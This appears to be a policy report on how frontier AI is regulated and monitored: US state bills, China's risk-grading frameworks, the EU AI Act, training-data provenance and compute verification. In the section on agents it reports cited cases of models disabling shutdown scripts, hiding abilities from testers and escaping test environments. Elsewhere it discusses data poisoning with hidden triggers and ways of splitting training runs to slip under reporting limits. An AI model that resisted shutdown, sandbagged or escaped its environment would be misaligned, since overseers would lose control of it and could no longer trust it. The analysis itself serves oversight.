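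The bill grew out of a wider proposal called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers that proposal the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws.

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would go much further. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains that the bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the last 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, the bill would limit the share of its compute that such a company could use for frontier research. The company would also have to wait a set period before using a new frontier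 model to automate that research.

A lawmaker might need a company-based tier to cap the share of compute that goes to research, because the cap applies to the company's total compute and no rule about a single model could impose it. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the waiting period.

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors, but they think developers could avoid its requirements. By their reading, only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold. A company that spent $900 million on such models and $600 million on smaller ones would stay below it despite spending $1.5 billion on research. A very large developer might also let independent start-ups do research with its models and benefit from the results. The first problem looks easier to fix, since legislators could count all research on general-purpose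 AI.

A companion bill, AB 1, would keep the structure of SB 53 but lower its compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and place outside evaluators inside companies. The lower threshold would have increased the number of covered models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list from two to 33. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *RTFB* (2026) that California's attorney general is co-sponsoring both bills. Both are at the very start of the legislative process.

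### Four hard cases

**A small firm with a very capable model.** The state laws can miss a small firm with a very capable model, because a firm that used fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer. The California report named Alibaba's QwQ-32B as a frontier model in March 2025. By the usual formula, a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations (10^26 / (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.2 × 10^14), compared with 15 trillion in the earlier examples. The law's definition therefore almost certainly excludes a model that the state's own experts considered frontier. Alibaba is a large company, but a small one could build a model of the same size.

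If the small firm did use more than 10^26 operations, it has the lighter duties and faces no fines for breaking them. A spending test would cover the firm if investors had given it billions, but only a test of the model itself would reliably cover it if it had found a cheap method.

**A large firm with a harmless model.** A retailer with $50 billion in revenue that builds a small customer-service model has no duties under the state laws, which is the right result. If it trains a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it is a large frontier developer with the full set of duties, even if the model turns out to be mediocre. Unlike the EU rules, SB 53 has no procedure that lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The unnecessary burden would be fairly small because the framework for a weak model could be short, though Illinois would still require a yearly audit.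 A test based on $1 billion in AI research spending would exclude the retailer if this was its only AI project.

The revenue threshold counts the revenue of every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A parent with $20 billion in revenue therefore can't avoid the upper tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary or research spin-off that earns nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators have long dealt with this kind of evasion in banking and labour law, and that it would be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

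A genuine spin-off is harder to classify. If the parent keeps a 30% stake and supplies the chips, the parent's revenue counts only if this arrangement amounts to control, which none of the three laws defines by a percentage. Two independent companies might also share a training run so that neither exceeds 10^26 operations alone. New York and Illinois partly address this by defining a "person" to include a group acting in concert, while SB 53 does not define the word. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research on AI models, but not companies that their researchers set up.

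New York's law appears to cover a foreign laboratory that posts a model's weights online, where New Yorkers can download them, if the model is above the compute threshold. The law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. The revenue threshold is not limited to American sales, so a laboratory that belongs to a large foreign group would also have the duties of a large developer.

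The attorney general can sue, but a company with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore the judgment, and banning it from operating in New York would not remove copies of the model that people had already downloaded. An American business that runs the model unaltered is not its developer and has no duties under these laws. A company-based tier can influence a foreign laboratory that has a large American business to protect. For a laboratory without one, the state would need to monitor the published model and the companies that use it.

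## Tiers set by use and number of users

A tier can also depend on how people use a model after its release. Use-based tiers group AI applications by setting, such as hiring, medicine or entertainment, with the heaviest duties in settings where a mistake would do the most harm. Reach-based tiers depend on how many people or firms rely on a model. Chinese guidance combines these criteria in a single grade, while EU law grades finished systems by use and lets the Commission consider reach when it classifies general-purpose models.

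### Three kinds of risk in China's framework

In September 2025 China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework through TC260, a committee that writes many of the country's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that experts from universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

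The framework sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a bias learned from training data. Application risks come from how people use it, such as to make deepfakes for fraud. Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists lost jobs and data centres' electricity use among its examples. A hospital's diagnostic tool could carry all three. It might report a symptom the patient doesn't have, a doctor might rely on it for a disease it was never meant to diagnose, and after some years junior doctors might lose the ability to diagnose without it.

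TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had only two categories of risk, inherent and application, and placed disruption of the social order and loss of control over AI under application. It also called for graded management of AI systems and for the registration of any system that reached "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity or worked in specific sectors, but gave no figure for the threshold. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) noted that the document categorised risks, whereas the EU AI Act sorts systems into four levels with requirements for each.

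Version 2.0 added a grading scheme as well as the third class of risk. It also replaced advice for each type of company with advice for each stage of a system's life. For example, engineers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model during development, and should keep logs during operation. The new version also covers open-weight models in much more depth. Its drafters worried that defects in a published model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. They proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Sheehan and Singer are right, because an assessment does not stop a criminal who already has the weights.

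### How the grades work

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has five risk levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the system's application scenario, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used.

Suppose a company builds three products on one model. A poetry app with 2,000 users would presumably be low-risk. A medical adviser with 5 million users would get a higher grade because of its setting and scale. An agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that can switch off parts of a power grid would be near the top, even with only a handful of users, because of its setting and its ability to act unaided. A tier based on training compute would treat the three products alike, because they share a model.

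The framework is much less definite about what a company has to do at each level. It mainly pairs kinds of risk with technical countermeasures. Its drafters ask each sector's regulators to adapt the grades to their own fields, so a bank and a hospital with the same grade could face different requirements. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a system's risk is considerable or major.

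Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification* describes a draft that also has five levels, based on the probability and severity of harm. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative effects, and ethics. The strictest applicable level decides the overall grade. For example, a care robot that might drop a patient could have a major grade in the physical world and a low grade in the other four domains. It would be a major risk overall, whereas averaging the grades would understate the danger.

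This rule makes overly cautious grades more common. If an assessor has a 10% chance of grading a harmless system too high in any one domain, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in five domains is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Adding domains would raise it further. The draft also relies on probability estimates, which are as hard to make here as for the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues discuss.

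### What binds Chinese companies

The framework is guidance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists version 2.0 among non-binding initiatives, and Geopolitechs's translation of the official announcement calls it a technical document "exploring risk grading methods".

China's binding rules come from separate regulations. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) identifies three as the core: provisions on recommendation algorithms (2022), provisions on synthetic media (2023) and interim measures on generative AI services (2023). Under the 2023 measures, services with "public opinion attributes" need a security assessment. This requirement already creates a use-based tier with legal force, but the tier depends mainly on a system's power to shape political discussion. The ability to help someone attack a power grid would not place a model in it. Other Chinese rules and standards cover training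 data, the registration of services and the labelling of AI-made content.

The five grades do not appear to have gained legal force in 2026. In July the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved an industry standard for managing AI risk, YD/T 7173-2026, which took effect on 1 November. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026) reports that the standard has four grades of its own (severe, high, medium and low). A small financial loss to an organisation is a low risk, while a shutdown of its key business or a leak of crucial data is severe. These examples concern damage to organisations and would suit a company's internal risk register better than a national scheme for protecting the public. The standard is also recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" in its number indicates.

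Agents may be the first to get a mandatory standard. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reports that a TC260 working group met in July to discuss a compulsory national standard on basic safety requirements for them. Its members also voted on whether to seek public comment on six guidance documents, which cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. These sector documents would probably attach specific duties to the grades, although they too would be guidance.

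In September 2026 TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced version 2.0. It keeps the three classes of risk and the three grading factors, and says that countermeasures should match the grade. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that companies have no legal obligation to follow the framework, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

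| Document | Date | Grades | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Calls for grading, without a scale | Guidance |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Five levels | Guidance, since replaced |
| National grading standard | In preparation since September 2025 | Five levels | Draft |
| YD/T 7173-2026 | In force since November 2026 | Four levels | Recommended industry standard |
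| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Same three grading factors as 2.0 | Guidance |

The yardstick gives large companies a reason to take the grades seriously, since they depend on the regulator's goodwill, but they can't know in advance which level an official will choose. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after version 1.0, and some of the labelling standards are now in force, though progress on the grades has been slower.

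### The EU's tiers for uses

The EU AI Act sorts AI applications into legally binding tiers. It bans some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and the safety parts of products such as medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must manage their risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Providers of systems such as chatbots have lighter transparency duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. Most other applications have few or no duties.

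The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally set the transparency duties and most high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission's proposal behind the July 2026 amendment delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. On that timetable, the Commission could start fining providers of general-purpose models 16 months before the high-risk rules apply to employers' hiring software.

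There are tiers for both uses and models because the companies that use a model and the company that provides it control different things. An employer knows that it is screening job applicants, but the model's provider may not. The employer cannot retrain the model, however, and if 500 employers use it, it is more efficient for the provider to look for a hidden bias once than for each employer to repeat the search. The model rules deal with faults that all the applications share, while the use rules deal with what happens to an applicant whom the software rejects.

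### Counting the users of a model

A model may be widely used without being very advanced or part of any high-risk system. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Paul Röttger, Dirk Hovy and colleagues proposed a way to measure this reach. They define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model, whether through a chatbot, an image generator or a programming interface, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Providers would report their user numbers every month, and the AI Office would combine the figures. A provider with a few thousand users would not have to report, while a model with millions could get additional oversight.

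Most companies already track how many people use their own products. It is much harder for them to count the people who use their models through other companies' products. Suppose a provider's chatbot has 4 million monthly users, and a bank has built the same model into an app with 6 million. The bank may appear as a single account in the provider's records. Even if the bank reports its figure, the regulator can't just add the two, because some people may use both. The total is 10 million if no one does and 6 million if every chatbot user also uses the bank's app. To find the true number, the companies would have to compare customer lists, which would intrude on people's privacy to settle a fairly minor question.

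A regulator could instead work with a range, since the true number of users lies between the largest single product's figure and the sum of all the products' figures. In this example, the overlap would not matter with a threshold of 5 million, but with a threshold of 8 million the regulator would need a survey or a rule for which end of the range counts.

Users of open-weight models are even harder to count. The provider can count downloads, but one downloaded copy may serve a million people while another sits unused on a laptop. Only the companies that run the copies know how many users they have. Requiring all of these companies to report would burden thousands of small firms, so a sensible rule would require reports only from those with large products, even though this would miss private use.

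### Reach in Annex XIII

The AI Act already includes the numbers of business users and end users among its criteria for designating a systemic-risk model. Under Annex XIII, which lists these criteria, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The annex sets no threshold for end users.

Business accounts are easier to count than people, because the provider has a contract with each customer. But a bank with 6 million customers and a florist with one shop each count as one account, and anyone who downloads the weights without registering is not counted. The Commission still has to decide whether a model belongs in the higher tier, and passing 10,000 business accounts is one consideration in that decision.

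Designating a popular but mediocre model could be contentious. The Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities, but the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a cheap model with 100 million users could argue that its model lacks such capabilities and so poses no systemic risk in the legal sense. The Act's recitals support the Commission, since they describe systemic risk as growing with both capability and reach. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues accept that politics may decide how far oversight should extend beyond the most advanced models, but warn that a reach criterion would bring in more providers and that regulators would need new expertise in effects such as bias and misinformation.

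### One model in many settings

The same general-purpose model can help a student with biology homework, a lender with a credit decision and a criminal with an attack on a hospital. A use-based rule works well for the student and the lender, but not for the criminal, who will not declare a purpose. Protection against deliberate misuse has to come from the model's safeguards, control over who gets access, or monitoring for signs of an attack.

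An agent's declared purpose is a less reliable guide to its actual danger, even when everyone is honest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that Framework 3.0 has a separate scheme for managing agents' risks. The dangers TC260 lists include an agent attacking another computer system on its own initiative to help with a legitimate task. TC260 also cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment into real systems. An office assistant that can do these things is dangerous even if its declared purpose is to arrange meetings.

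The Chinese grading factors can cover such an agent, because a high level of intelligence can raise a system's grade even when its purpose is harmless. Someone then has to measure what the agent can do, so a use-based tier for agents needs the same capability tests as a tier for models, with the same weaknesses.

### Late counts and small audiences

Regulators can count a new model's users only after its release. Suppose a start-up's model has 500,000 users at release and the number doubles every month. It passes a threshold of 10 million during the fifth month. If the regulator takes three months from the end of that month to classify it, the model will have 128 million users when the heavier duties begin.

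This objection is weaker for established companies. When the owner of a chatbot with 200 million users replaces the underlying model, it knows roughly how many people will use the new one on the first day. A rule could require the company to use its current number of users as the estimate and meet the duties before switching. Reach could then be measured early for the products with the most users, and the delay would mainly affect newcomers.

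A more serious problem is that a model with few users can still cause a catastrophe. For example, a chatbot with 50 million users might give bad advice that costs each of them an average of €2 a year, while a biological design tool with 200 users might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing €100 billion. The expected harm is €100 million a year in both cases. A threshold based on number of users would catch only the chatbot, and a test for dangerous biological abilities would catch only the design tool. Changing the user threshold would not help, since 200 users is below any figure a regulator could reasonably choose.

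### Dependence as a danger of its own

The reply to this objection is that reach was never meant as a measure of catastrophic abilities. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues argue that large-scale use can make even an unremarkable model harmful to society. If millions of people consult a slightly biased model every day, its errors could gradually distort what the public believes, even though no single answer would alarm a tester.

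Wide use of one model also removes the protection that comes from variety. Suppose ten employers each use different screening software, and each program wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 20%, even though the average error rate is the same. A fault or outage in a model that many banks or hospitals depend on would likewise affect all of them at once.

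This is a good argument for measuring reach, though the number of dependent firms in each sector would be more informative than the total number of users. The argument supports duties such as checking for bias, giving advance notice of changes, and planning how to keep services running if the model fails. A popular model of modest ability needs testing much less for whether it can help make a biological weapon. In the EU's higher tier, however, the provider of a model that the Commission designates for its reach has the same duties as the provider of one designated for dangerous capabilities, and has to rely on the Code of Practice or the Commission's judgement to adapt those duties to the model.

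## Monitoring training data and training runs

A regulator can count a model's users only after release, but the training data and the training run exist months earlier. The data determines much of what a model learns, including personal details, copyrighted text and any hidden trigger that an attacker has planted. Whether the model crosses a compute threshold depends on how much compute the training run uses. Because the developer holds most of the information about both, a regulator has to rely on the developer's records and on information from other companies, such as data brokers and cloud providers.

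### Records of where data came from

A supervisor would need to know which data sources the developer used, how it obtained and processed them, and whether anyone tampered with them. Engineers call this data provenance. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends listing each source with its exact version, its origin, the number of tokens and every processing step. Each entry should also have a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.

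The record should also include the mixture (how much each source contributes to training). In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, 80% of the text comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Raising the forums' share to 50% could produce a noticeably different model without changing the list of sources.

An auditor with access to the stored data can recompute the checksums and trace a sample of items back to their origin. The auditor can also compare the record with the reported training compute. Suppose a developer lists 15 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters but reports using 10^25 FLOP. The design-based formula implies that the run processed about 24 trillion tokens. The developer would have to explain the other 9 trillion, perhaps by showing that it trained the model on some of the data twice.

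These checks work best for data on the list. If engineers scraped a small website and never recorded it, every checksum would still match. When data is bought or borrowed, the developer may also know only its immediate supplier. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) gives the example of a university website that offers datasets for download. A company that uses them should find out whether the university made the data itself and whether outsiders can upload to the site.

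Poisoned examples are harder to find than missing entries. Sherman points out that access controls and encryption, the usual ways to protect data, do not solve this problem. They keep intruders out, but poisoned text can arrive in a web page that the developer chose to collect. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that some poisoning also gets past standard quality checks. Researchers are still working on filters to catch it.

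### The EU's public summary of training content

EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims at a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. The template, which the AI Office issued in July 2025, is six pages long and has three parts. The provider first identifies itself, the model and the broad types of data. It then lists its sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. Finally, it describes how it dealt with copyright restrictions and illegal content.

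The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights. A publisher, for example, might use it to find out that a model was trained on its website. But the template asks large providers to name only the top 10% of scraped domains, ranked by the amount of content taken, so a small site will usually be missing. The summary would be even less useful to a safety inspector, because providers need not say whether the data included, for instance, detailed laboratory methods for growing viruses.

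*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five public summaries of training content by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models. The AI Office could not enforce the duty to publish until August 2026, so providers faced little immediate risk if they published nothing. It is unclear how many major providers have published summaries since enforcement began.

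Blankvoort and colleagues also built a list of 242 checks for judging a summary's quality, 46 of them on scraped data. The checks cover whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and whether readers can find and understand it. The five providers filled in some parts adequately and had difficulty with others. Outsiders can judge clarity from the document alone, but they would need the underlying records to judge correctness, and only the provider and, on request, the regulator can see those.

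### China's sampling rules

Chinese rules call for companies to inspect training data as well as describe it. TC260, the standards committee behind China's AI safety framework, set out the method in a technical document on generative AI services in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company samples a source before collecting from it and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The company checks the data again after collection and may not train on a source that fails. "Harmful" here includes political content that the state forbids.

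The company then tests the training data as a whole. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Software that uses keywords and classifiers checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to detect common faults. The reviewers can accept at most 160 bad items. If 5% of the whole dataset were bad, they would expect to find 200 in the sample, and the chance of finding 160 or fewer would be about 1 in 500.

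The reviewers' sample of 4,000 documents is far too small to catch rare faults. If an attacker planted 200 poisoned documents among a billion, the chance that the reviewers would see even one is less than 1 in 1,000 (4,000 × 200 / 10^9 = 0.0008). The software would scan about 20 of the poisoned documents, but it searches for forbidden content, and a document that plants a hidden trigger can look harmless. Even if the software found all 20, the dataset would easily pass.

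The method also depends on the company being honest, since it can carry out the assessment itself. Companies don't generally publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how often a dataset fails. Still, these rules set a pass mark for the data itself, which the EU's summary does not.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which many companies already use to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects their products. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) proposes a basic set of entries, including a name, version, supplier, licence and checksum or similar code for each dataset and model. Datasets also need a sensitivity label, for example to show that they contain personal data, and models need a record of the earlier models they come from.

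A short list for an invented hospital chatbot might look like this:

| Component | Supplier | What the list records | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, version 2.1 | Large AI company | Checksum, commercial licence; training data "not disclosed" | Whether the company scraped websites without recording it |
| 40,000 patient questions for fine-tuning, March 2026 | Data broker | Checksum, "contains personal data"; original source "unknown" | Whether someone added 200 poisoned examples before the sale |
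| 1,200 leaflets that the chatbot searches | The hospital | Date of the listed version | What a leaflet contains if staff have edited it since |
| Software that connects the chatbot to the appointment system, version 4.2 | Volunteers | Checksum, open-source licence | A flaw that nobody has discovered yet |

A matching checksum proves that the hospital has the file on the list, but that file may have been poisoned before the broker computed the checksum. The list also describes the system's components, which can be a poor guide to what the system does. Friedman and Leiserson note that AI agents can connect to new tools and data while they work, which a fixed list cannot capture.

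The list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers found that the broker's dataset was poisoned, a hospital group with 50 AI systems could search its lists for the checksum and find the affected systems the same day. Without the lists, it would have to ask every supplier, and some might not know whether they had used the dataset.

Entries such as "unknown" are therefore worth including. Friedman and Leiserson want companies to document such gaps as "known unknowns" so that buyers can decide whether to accept them. They consider a dataset's ultimate origin, country and processing history too difficult to standardise for now. A dataset that combines web pages from 60 countries has no obvious country of origin, and its current owner may not know how it was filtered five years ago.

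Adoption of these lists appears to be at an early stage, though nobody has measured it well. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have published 48 fields, which they call minimum elements but describe as "not mandatory". The two main data formats for software lists can now include models and datasets. Several companies sell tools, and a few large contractors claim to keep such lists internally. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation with much of the same information for high-risk systems, though not in this form.

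Because there is no agreed minimum, Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments first require suppliers to keep track of their components and answer questions about them. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software. This is a practical first step, but customers would have to trust suppliers' answers until outside auditors or a shared standard were available.

### Checking a declared training run

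To check a training run, a supervisor needs to know how many chips the developer used, for how long and how efficiently, and the size of the model and its training data. The developer has all this information. EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy consumption, and the AI Office can request these figures.

Erben and colleagues recommend that a provider's notification include its cluster specifications, expected utilisation, method for estimating compute, shortest and longest likely training times, and a schedule. They cite Meta's technical report on Llama 3 as a good example of most of this. The supervisor can then check whether the design-based and hardware-based estimates agree, and compare both with electricity use.

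In the earlier invented example, 16,000 chips trained a 400-billion-parameter model in 65 days, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer declared only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, the cloud company's invoice for about 25 million chip-hours would imply 10% utilisation, compared with the usual 20% to 60%. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run would also have used about 35 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while the declared total would have needed about 9 gigawatt-hours at normal utilisation.

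The developer might answer that most of the chip-hours went to experiments, which the EU's counting rules leave out. The supervisor would need logs of individual jobs to check this. A smaller lie would be harder to detect, even with the invoice. If the true total was 1.3 × 10^25 and the developer declared 9.5 × 10^24, the implied utilisation would fall from 40% to 29%, which is plausible. Triangulation can therefore expose large errors but can't settle cases close to the threshold.

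Erben and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch of more than tenfold between a provider's estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This seems too lenient, since they also report that the two estimation methods usually agree to within a factor of two. A threefold mismatch would already justify asking for the job logs.

A developer determined to commit fraud could make all its own documents agree, so records from the cloud company, which the developer doesn't write, are better evidence. Cloud companies collect data on their customers' use for billing and to monitor performance. A customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks is probably training a large model. The supervisor can then use the hardware-based formula to calculate a rough upper limit on the size of the run and refine it with measurements of data traffic between the chips, but would still not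 know what the model learned.

### What an undeclared run leaves behind

A developer that declares nothing still needs chips and electricity. Erben and colleagues describe how a regulator could map large clusters from company announcements, chip makers' sales records and mandatory reports like those under Executive Order 14110. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Satellite images and unusual electricity use could reveal an unreported cluster, but Erben and colleagues consider such surveillance intrusive and would use it only as a last resort against suspected persistent fraud.

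How easily a training run can be detected depends on its size and on how long the developer is willing to wait. At 40% utilisation and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-class chips would take about a month and draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide in a building. On 1,000 chips, the same run would take almost eight years, too long to be practical. But a run of 10^25 FLOP on 1,000 chips would take about nine and a half months and draw only 1.4 megawatts, no more than an ordinary small data centre. Searching for large clusters could therefore work for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP but would be much less reliable for the EU's threshold of 10^25.

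Once a model is released, a regulator can also roughly estimate its training compute from its test results. If a developer declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP but the model performed like others trained with 5 × 10^25, the declaration would look suspicious. The mismatch would not prove that the developer lied, because distillation can also make a model perform far better than its official compute would suggest. The regulator cannot run these tests on a model that the developer keeps to itself.

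Employees may be the best source of information about training runs that outside measurements would miss. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether staff at AI and cloud companies need more specific protection. However, a regulator can hardly plan its monitoring around the chance that an employee will report a run.

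Monitoring would be more systematic if chips kept tamper-proof logs of their own work. Inspectors could compare the logs with declared runs if they also knew where all the chips were. Erben and colleagues say the technology is not available yet and that a complete system would need cooperation from governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, go further and propose a worldwide chip registry and hardware that stops a training run at a set number of operations. They want governments to be able to pause AI development, and they acknowledge that not all of these mechanisms are ready for use.

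### Cloud companies and their customers

Banks have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and cloud companies could do the same for anyone who rents large amounts of computing power. They would record the customer's ownership, its purpose and any signs of risk. Executive Order 14110 included a plan for reports on foreign customers, which lapsed with the order. The EU AI Act and the three American state laws on frontier models do not require cloud companies to check customers this way.

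The United States has instead introduced customer checks through its export controls, which aim to limit China's access to advanced chips. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet, including by renting out access to chips, was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

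Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used the chips in a Norwegian data centre through the British company Nscale. The customer on paper was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

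A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls in this way, though the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its purpose more broadly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide. It also covers later transfers and changes of use, so a data centre can't avoid it by finding Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February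 2027, to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100-class chip performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, or 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 chips. This is strict, because 750 such chips at 40% utilisation would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. ByteDance's 2,000 newer chips in Norway, at about 36,000 units each, would total six times the limit.

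Data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct and indirect ownership, according to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). This can be hard. *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports on internal records of Megaspeed, which supplies AI computing in South-east Asia. Alibaba's Singapore unit appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits. The records also include about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. A contract between two subsidiaries does not identify the chips' end user, so a checker would have to follow the whole series of contracts.

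The rule gives officials information about who is renting chips, but it is of limited use for risk tiers. Whether it applies depends on the customer's nationality, and it doesn't require anyone to report what the customer trains. An American start-up could rent 50,000 chips without triggering it. A supervisor who wanted to find every large training run would need similar checks on all large customers.

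The measures for the two stages have very different standing:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU documentation of compute, training time and energy | Law; the AI Office can request it |
| EU public summary of training content | Law; the AI Office can enforce it for new models |
| US licences for chips that serve Chinese firms remotely | Law, though officials are taking comments until 19 January 2027 |
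| China's sampling of training data | Recommended national standard |
| AI bill of materials | Voluntary guidance and proposals |
| Customer checks by cloud companies for all large training runs | Proposal |
| Worldwide chip registry | Proposal |
| Tamper-proof logs and training limits in chips | Research |
| Reliable detection of poisoned data | Research |

### Trade secrets, split runs and foreign data centres

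Companies object that detailed records would reveal trade secrets, such as a data mixture that took years of experiments to find. For this reason, Friedman and Leiserson expect the entries on data origin to stay empty for many of the most widely used models. But a company can tell a regulator things that it doesn't tell the public, and some checks reveal very little. If security researchers publish the checksum of a poisoned dataset, a provider can search its records for a match without showing anyone the rest.

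The objection therefore applies to full public disclosure, but only weakly to confidential inspection. Confidential inspection has its own risk, because an office holding every company's training methods would be an obvious target for spies. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining the most sensitive records on the company's premises. Customers would still be at a disadvantage, because a hospital buying a chatbot, for example, would see only the information the company makes public.

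A developer could also split a run between several sites so that no cloud company sees all of it. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the computation for the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, each would see 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and none would have to report the developer under a rule covering customers above 10^25. The November rule partly addresses this by adding up data centres that work together over a network. For unrelated cloud companies, the regulator would have to set a lower reporting limit, perhaps 10^24, and add the reports together by ultimate owner. A developer with well-hidden shell companies might still avoid detection. But splitting a run does not change the number of parameters or tokens, so the design-based estimate still works once the regulator knows the model exists.

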